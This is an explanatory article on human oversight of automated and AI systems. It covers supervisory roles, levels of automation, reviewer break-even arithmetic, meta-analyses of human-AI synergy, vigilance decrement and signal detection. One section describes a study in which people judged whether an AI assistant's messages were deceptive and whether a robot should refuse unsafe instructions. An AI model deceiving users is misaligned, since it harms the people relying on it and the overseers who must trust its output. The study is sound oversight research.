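# Human oversight of automated systems: when it improves performance, and how supervising differs from skilled collaboration

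## The roles a person can have beside an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person watches, checks or corrects what the system does. Pilots oversee autopilots, and plant operators oversee the computers that run a chemical process. People in medicine, hiring, the courts and welfare offices similarly oversee software that classifies cases or recommends decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rationale is that machines make mistakes, and a person overseeing one should notice and correct some of them. How well this works depends on what the person's job is, and "oversight" covers several different jobs.

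*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a general framework for oversight with a radiologist who reads a head CT scan for an acute haemorrhage, a fresh bleed inside the skull. An AI tool has already analysed the scan, highlighted suspect regions and attached a probability of haemorrhage. Gaube and colleagues treat using the tool and overseeing it as separate roles that one person can hold at once. As a user, the radiologist interprets the images with the tool's help and decides whether the patient needs urgent treatment. As an overseer, she overrides the tool when it is wrong and reports recurring faults to the people who can repair it. A hospital could also remove most of her role as a user by letting the software sort the scans by itself and asking someone to monitor it.

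### In the loop, on the loop, and supervisory control

The usual name for these roles is "human in the loop". *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the phrase to military engineering and finds its first clear appearance in print in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The loop was a control loop, a circuit in which a system measures and corrects its own error, and the human was one component of it. Engineers found this component awkward because people adapt, which lets them compensate for a badly designed system but also means that no equation describes them reliably. Birmingham and Taylor, who worked on such systems in the 1950s, wanted the human's part to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Later writers used the phrase for people who train an algorithm, people who take part in a simulation, and almost any other human involvement.

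In 2019 a European Commission expert group gave "human in the loop" a meaning closer to oversight. In Anderson and Fort's summary, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, while a human on the loop can intervene in its design and monitor its operation. The group also defined a "human in command", who oversees the system's wider effects and decides when to use it.

A narrower pair of definitions is more useful for testing whether oversight works. A human is *in the loop* when they must act or approve before the system's output takes effect, and *on the loop* when the output takes effect unless they step in. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. A CT report that needs the radiologist's signature waits until she signs it, whereas if the software reorders the patient queue on its own, its ranking stands unless she intervenes. A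 radiologist who signs every report without reading it is only nominally in the loop.

*Supervisory control* is an older, more exact idea that describes a fuller role. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, while the machine does the task. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compare this with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send summaries back. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and effectors and responds to new information under the supervisor's general authority. The broader sense also covers a computer that only processes data for display, or that turns commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The report's simplest example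 is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

The supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. Feedback within the cycle varies in speed: small adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a moderate delay, and lessons from experience change the next plan only after a long delay. The work is intermittent and requires judgement more than hand-eye coordination.

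The radiologist with her marked scan does rather little of the supervisor's job described in this cycle. She monitors and intervenes, but she doesn't set goals for the tool or give it instructions, and she learns only if somebody later tells her whether the patient had a bleed.

### Stages and levels of automation

The same software can leave radiologists at two hospitals with quite different work. One way to describe the difference is the ten-level scale of *levels of automation* that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it carries out the action unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level ten, it decides and acts without regard to the person. Moving from approval to veto changes the person's role from a human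 in the loop to a human on the loop.

A single scale does not show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a high or a low level:

- *Acquiring information.* Software gathers the data, and may choose which images the radiologist sees first.
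- *Analysing it.* Software highlights regions of the scan and computes the probability of a haemorrhage.
- *Deciding.* Software recommends a diagnosis, or ranks the patient as urgent.
- *Acting.* Software files the report or alerts the surgical team.

The CT tool automates much of the analysis and leaves deciding and acting to the radiologist. Even this seemingly modest automation affects her decision, which now starts from the tool's analysis. If she looks only at the highlighted regions, she will miss any bleed that the tool failed to highlight. Parasuraman and colleagues built their model around this kind of effect. In their view, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who chooses a stage and a level also chooses the job that remains for the person.

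### Monitor, reviewer and skilled collaborator

Three roles recur across very different industries. A *passive monitor* only watches a system until it fails, and then has to act. A *reviewer* accepts, changes or rejects the machine's output case by case. In *skilled collaboration*, a trained person does part of the task continuously with the machine and gets feedback on the result.

| | Passive monitor | Reviewer | Skilled collaborator |
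|---|---|---|---|
| Between failures | Watches, with little else to do | Works through cases, including the many that the machine got right | Carries on with a share of the task |
| Sees | Status displays and alarms | The machine's output, usually beside the case itself | The task as it unfolds, and the machine's part in it |
| Learns the outcome | When something visibly goes wrong | Often late or never, unless somebody follows up the case | Usually during the task, from the effect of each action |
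| May change | Can stop the system or take over | The single output under review | Their own actions, and often how much the machine does |
| Example | Operator of a plant that runs itself | Radiologist who checks a marked scan | Surgeon who steers a robotic instrument |

The columns describe roles, and people move between them. A pilot who hand-flies an approach is collaborating with the aircraft's systems, but the same pilot may be close to a passive monitor during hours of cruise on autopilot. Supervisory control can also become passive monitoring if the plans never change and the computer needs no new instructions.

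*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that determine whether a person in any of these roles can reduce risk. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would make a difference. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would avert it. They need self-control, so that they can decide on the action and carry it through. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to avert the harm.

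These conditions show where each role is weak. A monitor who cannot intervene can only watch the harm happen. A stop button gives the monitor causal power, but self-control can still fail. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, as overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles might be. A reviewer has power over each output and a stream of cases to attend to. The reviewer more often lacks knowledge, because the machine's answer may look plausible when it is wrong. By doing part of the task, a collaborator gains some of the knowledge that the other two have to get from a screen, but the work also takes attention that could have gone to checking the machine.

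Designers can have the machine monitor the person, rather than the reverse. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM* on lessons from aviation, recommends that they consider this arrangement. Spelling checkers already work this way. The software marks possible mistakes in what the person writes, and nobody has to stay alert for a rare failure of the software.

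### What oversight is supposed to achieve

Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they set out three increasingly demanding aims.

*Handover* means that the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. To do this safely, the person must know enough about the current situation. If the CT tool crashes, for example, the radiologist reads the scan unaided.

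*Error detection* means finding inadequate outputs while the system still appears to work, and deciding whether to override them. Its success depends on whether the error can be detected at all, whether this overseer can detect it, and whether the available intervention would help.

*Synergy*, the third aim, requires the person to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. It is the only aim that accounts for the errors the overseer adds. The need to leave right outputs alone is easy to overlook. A radiologist who rejected every mark on every scan would reject all the false ones, but she would also reject the correct ones, and her patients would get no benefit from the tool.

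Some of the other reasons to keep a person in the loop have little to do with accuracy. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, separate corrective roles (catching errors, fitting a decision to unusual circumstances, countering bias) from roles of resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. A court may want a human judge because people accept reasons from a judge, or because it seems degrading to leave someone's liberty to software. Accuracy figures cannot settle whether that is right. The distinction does rule out defending a role as a safety measure when its real purpose is to have someone to answer for the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that failures in these set-ups often lie outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid turning that person into a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers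 to choose among the roles openly and to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

### Better than what?

Even when accuracy is the only concern, whether oversight helps depends on what the person and machine together are compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the result *augmentation* when the two together do better than the person alone, and *synergy* when they do better than either alone. If *H*, *M* and *T* are the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, augmentation means *T* > *H* and synergy means *T* > max(*H*, *M*). Synergy implies augmentation, but not the reverse.

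The two answers differ in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI prediction. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the combination was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same researchers gave people from the same participant pool the same kind of help with classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a synergy of 9 points over people alone. Over the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the average was augmentation without synergy.

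The appropriate baseline depends on what would happen without the pair. Where law, ethics or safety rules prohibit full automation, the realistic alternative is a person working alone, so augmentation is a fair test. Where the machine could run unattended and an organisation adds a person to make it safer, the pair has to outperform the machine. If the machine is also better than the person at the task, a pair that outperforms it has achieved synergy. Much of the case for human oversight concerns this second situation, and evidence that an AI tool helps doctors or judges do better than they did before is not relevant to it.

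### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why the second situation is so hard on the person. Designers, she argued, tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can. They leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Yet the machine is there because it does the job better than the operator. It may decide faster than a person can follow and weigh more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear how far that judgement can be trusted. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task".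 Taking over is no easier, because the operator has to step in when something is already wrong, with little knowledge of the current state of the process and with skills that have faded from disuse. She described the paradox that automation gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone in continuous control.

Bainbridge's short paper presents an argument about process plants and flight decks, supported by a few earlier studies but not tested by an experiment of her own. It applies most directly to the passive monitor. A radiologist is somewhat better placed because she can read the scan herself. Sterz and colleagues nonetheless find the same irony in some AI-based medical diagnostics, where the system is overseen by the people whose imperfections it was meant to overcome. Bainbridge also knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep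 the operators from switching the process to manual.

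## When a human reviewer raises accuracy and when one lowers it

Bainbridge doubted that a person could usefully check a machine that does the job better than they do. To find out whether a reviewer helps, one can count the machine's mistakes they correct and the right answers they change to wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes.

### Corrections and new mistakes

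Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 cases and gets 900 of them right. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 40 of the 100 errors, a *catch rate* (*c*) of 0.40. The reviewer also replaces 45 of the 900 right answers with wrong ones, a *wrongful override rate* (*w*) of 0.05. After the review, 895 answers are right, five fewer than before. Accuracy falls despite the low override rate because the machine is right nine times as often as it is wrong, which gives the reviewer nine times as many chances to introduce an error as to correct one.

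If *a* is the machine's accuracy, the accuracy of the reviewed output is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Subtracting *a* gives the change that the review makes, (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*. This is positive only if

*c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct. When the machine is 90% accurate, the catch rate must be more than 9 times the wrongful override rate, and when it is 99% accurate, more than 99 times. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 8, which is too low in both cases.

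| Machine's accuracy | Ratio *c*/*w* needed to break even | Highest *w* that breaks even when *c* = 0.40 | Accuracy after review when *c* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% | 78.50% |
| 80% | 4 | 10% | 84.00% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 89.50% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% | 92.25% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 94.45% |

The last column shows one reviewer paired with five machines. The reviewer raises the weakest machine's accuracy by 8.5 points and lowers the strongest's by 4.5. This reviewer starts to lower accuracy once *a* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is 88.9% here. An organisation that upgrades its software but keeps its review procedure can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one. In practice, *c* and *w* will also change, since the errors that remain after an upgrade may be the hardest to see.

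A reviewer is in effect a test for machine errors, with sensitivity *c* and false-alarm rate *w*. When errors are rare, even a good reviewer raises mostly false alarms, just as a good screening test does when few people have the disease.

If a reviewer approves everything, *c* and *w* are both zero and accuracy does not change. If a reviewer ignores the machine and answers every case unaided, the final accuracy is the reviewer's own, so review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still improve on the machine, but only by overriding it mainly where it is wrong.

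An organisation can check the break-even condition by counting the changes that turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. For the reviewer to raise accuracy, more than half of these must be corrections. In the example, 40 of 85 are, or 47%. This check requires knowing the true answer in the cases the reviewer changed. Estimating *c* also requires following up a sample of the cases the reviewer approved, because any errors the reviewer missed are among them.

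Researchers usually report these two quantities as *overreliance* and *underreliance*. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gives the common definitions, in which overreliance is the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person accepts and underreliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. For a yes-or-no decision, overreliance is 1 − *c* and underreliance is *w*. With more possible answers, overreliance can be lower than 1 − *c*, because a person may replace one wrong answer with another, which counts neither as overreliance nor towards the catch rate.

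### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that an error the reviewer catches would have done *k* times as much harm, on average, as an error the reviewer introduces. The condition becomes *c*/*w* > (1/*k*) × *a*/(1 − *a*). With a 90% accurate machine and *k* = 10, the required ratio drops from 9 to 0.9, and the reviewer who lost five answers in a thousand is now well worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful, it may be right to keep a person who prevents such errors even if the machine is more accurate on average. They suggest scoring systems by the expected harm from each kind of error. A reviewer who catches many trivial mistakes but occasionally introduces a grave one has a *k* below 1, which raises the required ratio instead.

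The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and other reasons for human review, such as legitimacy and accountability, which Crootof and colleagues separate from error correction. It can show how much accuracy a court gives up to have a human judge, but not whose cases the reviewer gets wrong, which matters for fairness.

Finally, the formula assumes that the reviewer sees every case. If the system sends only its doubtful cases to a person, *a* is the machine's accuracy on those cases. This is lower than its overall accuracy, so the ratio the reviewer has to reach is also lower.

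### What 106 experiments found

Few studies report *c* and *w* directly, but many report the accuracy of people, machines and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured all three. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments with 370 results. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence applies much more to reviewers and people who take advice than to passive monitors.

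The meta-analysis combined scores in different units by using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Pooled *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
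| The better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the person alone was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone but not the better of the two partners, and the result depended heavily on which partner was better. Adding the AI's advice produced a gain over both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, leaving the final say to a person lost part of the AI's advantage.

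The AI was 73% accurate on both the fake hotel reviews and the bird images described earlier, so the break-even ratio was about 2.7 for each. Human review raised accuracy on the birds and lowered it on the hotel reviews. The published averages are not enough to calculate *c* and *w* separately, but they do limit them. On the birds, people gained 17 of a possible 27 points over the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they lost 4 points, so they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers even if they corrected none of its mistakes. If they corrected 40% of its mistakes, they spoiled about 20% of its right answers.

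People's skill at the task may explain the difference. Without the AI, they were good at the birds but barely better than chance on the hotel reviews. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. He and his co-authors offer this as a hypothesis, which their data cannot test because they pooled average scores rather than individual decisions. It does fit the arithmetic, since someone who can often work out the right answer has a way to tell when the AI is wrong, while someone close to guessing will override its correct answers about as often as its errors.

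When the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination's gain over people alone was *g* = 0.74, larger than the average across all the experiments. An employer who compares staff before and after they receive the tool can therefore easily misjudge the system, because the largest improvements tend to appear where the tool would have done even better alone. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommended randomised comparisons of people, AI and the combination.

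The difference between kinds of task is less certain. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was based on 34 results and was not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks leave more room to divide the work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to each in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps.

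The estimated loss of synergy did not depend on any single experiment, since it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers left out one result, experiment or paper at a time. The augmentation figure is less certain, because the researchers found signs that journals more readily publish favourable comparisons with the unaided person. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, so −0.23 poorly predicts the effect in any particular hospital or office. The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

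### Newer AI, similar pattern

In 2024 the researchers hoped that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, would make synergy easier to reach. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this with an almost entirely new set of studies. Generative AI improved people's performance by about as much as the older systems had (*g* = 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers). People and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

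That second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments. More than nine in ten of the results collected lack a measurement of the AI working alone, so they cannot show whether the person helped or hurt relative to the machine. Removing eight outlying experiments shrank the loss to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, so the exact values deserve some caution. The newest models are missing because studies had to pass peer review before they could be included.

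In the update, synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task (*p* = 0.031), an association that bears on the choice between reviewing and collaborating. The researchers tested many such associations without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they treat this one as a hypothesis for future experiments. The association is in the same direction as the results of the three small experiments in the earlier analysis.

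### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to become good reviewers. They went back through the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants could learn from. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback*, which means telling participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

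The objection matters because, to override selectively, a reviewer has to know which kinds of case the machine gets wrong and how far to trust their own opinion on those cases. A newcomer lacks this knowledge, and reviewing a hundred cases teaches them little of it unless they see the right answers. Seeing the answers lets them discover, for example, that the machine fails on blurred images and that their own guesses there are better. That should raise *c* without raising *w*.

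The re-analysis gives this argument modest support. Synergy averaged −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, and neither average was clearly different from zero. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not, which Berger and colleagues call tentative evidence.

The pattern was stronger where the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, a clear loss. With both, it was 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the advice was right. This would account for the earlier finding that explanations made no difference on average, since most experiments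 with explanations left out feedback.

All of this evidence is correlational. None of the papers' experiments assigned only some participants to receive feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other respects, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Berger and colleagues added the other recorded characteristics to their models one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. That makes a confounder somewhat less likely but cannot replace an experiment that varies feedback. Averages over a whole session might also understate learning, because they mix a participant's first attempts with the last. In three data sets with case-by-case records, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals.

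Most workplaces also provide much poorer feedback than these laboratories. Berger and colleagues found that in 94 of the 98 results with feedback, participants learned the answer after every case, on tasks such as screening baggage X-rays, sorting recyclables and predicting basketball games. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed disease, or may never be told. When a judge detains someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended if released. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late, noisy or missing feedback obstructs learning, so their laboratory figures show what a good learning environment might achieve.

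Rewards for being right can also change the catch rate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared incentive schemes for people working with AI advice in an experiment with 180 participants. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and raised joint performance, whereas static ones led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. A catch rate measured in one experiment therefore depends partly on how the experimenters paid and informed participants.

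### How many errors could a person correct?

The pooled studies leave open whether people could make useful corrections that current arrangements fail to use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on tasks that resemble overseeing AI. Its 3,957 items included judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as unsafe, along with questions of fact and cultural knowledge. The study recruited 416 people online. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Voting like this usually makes human accuracy look higher. On the cultural questions, groups of three scored 71.0%, compared with 60.2% for individuals.

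Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. An ideal chooser, who always picked the right answer when either side had it, would have scored 78.0%. The gap arises because people and model erred on different items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, the share of all items on which the human answer would correct the model. The 15.5% is the *risk*, the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the break-even condition, opportunity is (1 − *a*)*c* and risk is *aw*. Dividing the opportunity by the model's error rate gives a catch rate of about 0.37, and dividing the risk by the model's accuracy gives a wrongful override rate of about 0.24. The unaided participants never saw the model's answer,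 so these rates describe a policy of always replacing that answer with theirs. The catch rate is 1.5 times the wrongful override rate, but it would have to be 1.9 times as high to break even at the model's accuracy. The policy would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points, the gap between the model and the people.

On seven of the eight sets of tasks, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did, even though Gemini was more accurate than people overall. The two models tended to fail on the same items. For catching errors, a reviewer's accuracy matters less than whether their mistakes differ from the machine's.

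On robot tasks with explicitly named objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused two unsafe ones that people would have allowed. But people also refused 15 harmless instructions that Sonnet accepted. If carrying out a dangerous instruction is far worse than refusing a harmless one, counting right answers understates the value of a human check here.

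### When AI assistance lowers the catch rate

Shi and colleagues then studied people who had help from an AI. In one arrangement, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and with no indication of its confidence. In another, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. The table compares each group with the model that helped it. The override rates and ratios are calculated from the published percentages.

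| | Human accuracy | Catch rate *c* | Wrongful override rate *w* | *c*/*w* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, against Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Unaided, against Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 10.9% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were right on far fewer of the items that the model got wrong, and they spoiled fewer of its right answers. Both changes would be expected if their judgements had moved towards the model's. With Sonnet's candidates this was a bad trade, because *c* fell proportionally more than *w*. With Gemini's subtasks *w* fell further, and the assisted group did slightly better than Gemini alone. But the opportunity still shrank from 13.2% of items to about 8%, which left fewer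 human corrections for any later check to use.

How participants used the help suggests a possible cause. On the deception items, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though nothing marked Sonnet's preference. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the person began, so people mostly reviewed finished answers instead of dividing the work with it as intended.

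Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate recruitment round and have no record showing random assignment, so the assisted and unaided groups may have contained different kinds of people. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people answering the robot items unaided. The catch rates are based on each model's standalone answers, which could differ from the advice a participant saw. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is large enough to take seriously, but a randomised trial would have to confirm that the assistance caused it.

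### Why choosing between the answers recovered little

Another way to use the opportunity is to collect the human and machine answers separately and have a rule, called a *router*, choose between them. If the router picks the human answer on a share *s* of the opportunity items and a share *u* of the risk items, accuracy changes by *s*(1 − *a*)*c* − *u* × *aw*. An ideal router has *s* = 1 and *u* = 0. A router that cannot distinguish the two kinds of item has *s* = *u* and only mixes the two sources, so it cannot be more accurate than the better one.

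The routers that Shi and colleagues tested were closer to the second case. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each combination after the fact, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. A simple rule that chose the side with more consistent answers across repeated attempts gained 0.9 points over Sonnet on the test items, whereas an ideal chooser would have gained about 12.

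The routers relied mostly on confidence, which only weakly predicted who was right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the same comparison for human answers, agreement among the three people was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. A router that used human answers more often therefore added human mistakes along with corrections. One rule sent 83 more questions to people than the simple rule did, which fixed 17 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 16 new ones. With Gemini, the same type of rule never chose the human answer and missed all 418 available corrections.

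Confident errors were the hardest to correct. On 39 items in the unsafe robot tasks, people had the right answer but Sonnet gave the same wrong one every time it was asked, and the simple rule kept Sonnet's answer on all of them. The simple rule and two routers that read the question's content all missed the same corrections, about 59% of the available human corrections on the robot and deception tasks and 3% to 4% on the other tasks.

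## Watching for rare failures

Unlike a reviewer, a passive monitor may watch for hours without having to respond to anything, and can correct a failure only after noticing it. As the machine improves, failures become rarer and therefore harder to notice. Experimenters have studied several reasons for this separately.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test of how well British military personnel could keep watch. They watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they detected and the longer they took to report them. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Mackworth later found that people did better with shorter sessions, breaks and feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also helped for a short time.

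The decline also appears in tasks closer to real work. In a 1978 simulation of air traffic control, 26 men and 26 women watched a screen with 16 targets for two hours. Ten times every half hour, the characters beside a target changed in a specified way. Participants took longer to notice these changes as the session went on, and men and women slowed by similar amounts.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decrement. One is underload, in which the task offers so little to do that attention drifts. The other is depletion, in which close watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. Breaks should help in either case, so Mackworth's results do not settle which explanation is right. The question matters for design because underload is a reason to give the monitor more to do, while depletion is a reason to give the monitor less.

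Watchers may also see as well as before but become more reluctant to report anything, because they have learned how rarely anything happens. Distinguishing this from a loss of attention requires some theory.

### Why a careful observer can miss most errors

*Signal detection theory* treats how well an observer can tell errors from normal operation separately from how much evidence the observer wants before raising an alarm. Suppose *x* is how suspicious a machine output looks to the observer. For correct outputs, *x* varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs, it follows the same curve centred on *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the observer's *sensitivity*. If *d′* is 0, errors look exactly like correct outputs. If *d′* is 2, errors usually look more suspicious, but the curves overlap.

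Because of the overlap, the observer needs a *decision threshold*, a value of *x* above which they flag an output. Flagging an error is a *hit*, and flagging a correct output is a *false alarm*. A lower threshold produces more of both. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, the observer needs a higher *d′*.

With *d′* = 2, the neutral threshold is 1, halfway between the centres of the two curves. An observer who uses it catches 84% of the errors and flags 16% of the correct outputs. But this is a poor policy for someone who wants to be right as often as possible when errors are rare. That person should flag an output only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, this happens when

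*x* > *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

The first term on the right is the neutral threshold, and the second raises it as errors become rarer. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the threshold is 1 + 2.3 = 3.3. An average error has an *x* of 2, so most errors fall below the threshold. The table applies several policies to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Observer's policy | Threshold | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Overall accuracy |
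|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | None | 0 | 0 | 99.00% |
| Maximise accuracy | 3.30 | 10 | 5 | 99.05% |
| Treat a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 2.15 | 44 | 158 | 97.86% |
| Use the neutral threshold | 1.00 | 84 | 1,571 | 84.13% |

The observer who maximises accuracy misses 90 of 100 errors even when paying full attention. The neutral observer catches 74 more but raises over 1,500 extra false alarms. If each of those replaced a right output with a wrong one, the neutral observer would fall far short of the break-even condition for reviewers. Misses can therefore result from rational caution as well as from inattention, and a supervisor who looked only at overall accuracy could hardly tell a careful observer from one who had stopped watching.

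Under the same policy, the observer catches 84% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, 46% when a tenth are, and only 0.7% when one in a thousand is. Urging this observer to concentrate would not help much. An organisation that wants more errors caught can stress that misses are worse than false alarms, which lowers the threshold, or it can make errors easier to see. At an error rate of 1%, raising *d′* from 2 to 3 would increase the share of errors caught from 10% to 49%, even if the observer cared only about accuracy.

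False alarms help explain why an observer misses errors. If hits (errors correctly reported) and false alarms both fall, the observer has probably become stricter about what to report as an error. If only hits fall, the observer's sensitivity, or ability to tell errors from normal operation, has fallen, as one would expect from someone who has stopped paying attention.

### Rare targets in baggage and mammograms

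In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial version of baggage screening. When the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* with many other kinds of image.

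A double step on Mackworth's clock is over in a moment, so a brief lapse is enough to miss it. By contrast, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person moves on. Searchers who miss a target have had the chance to look for longer.

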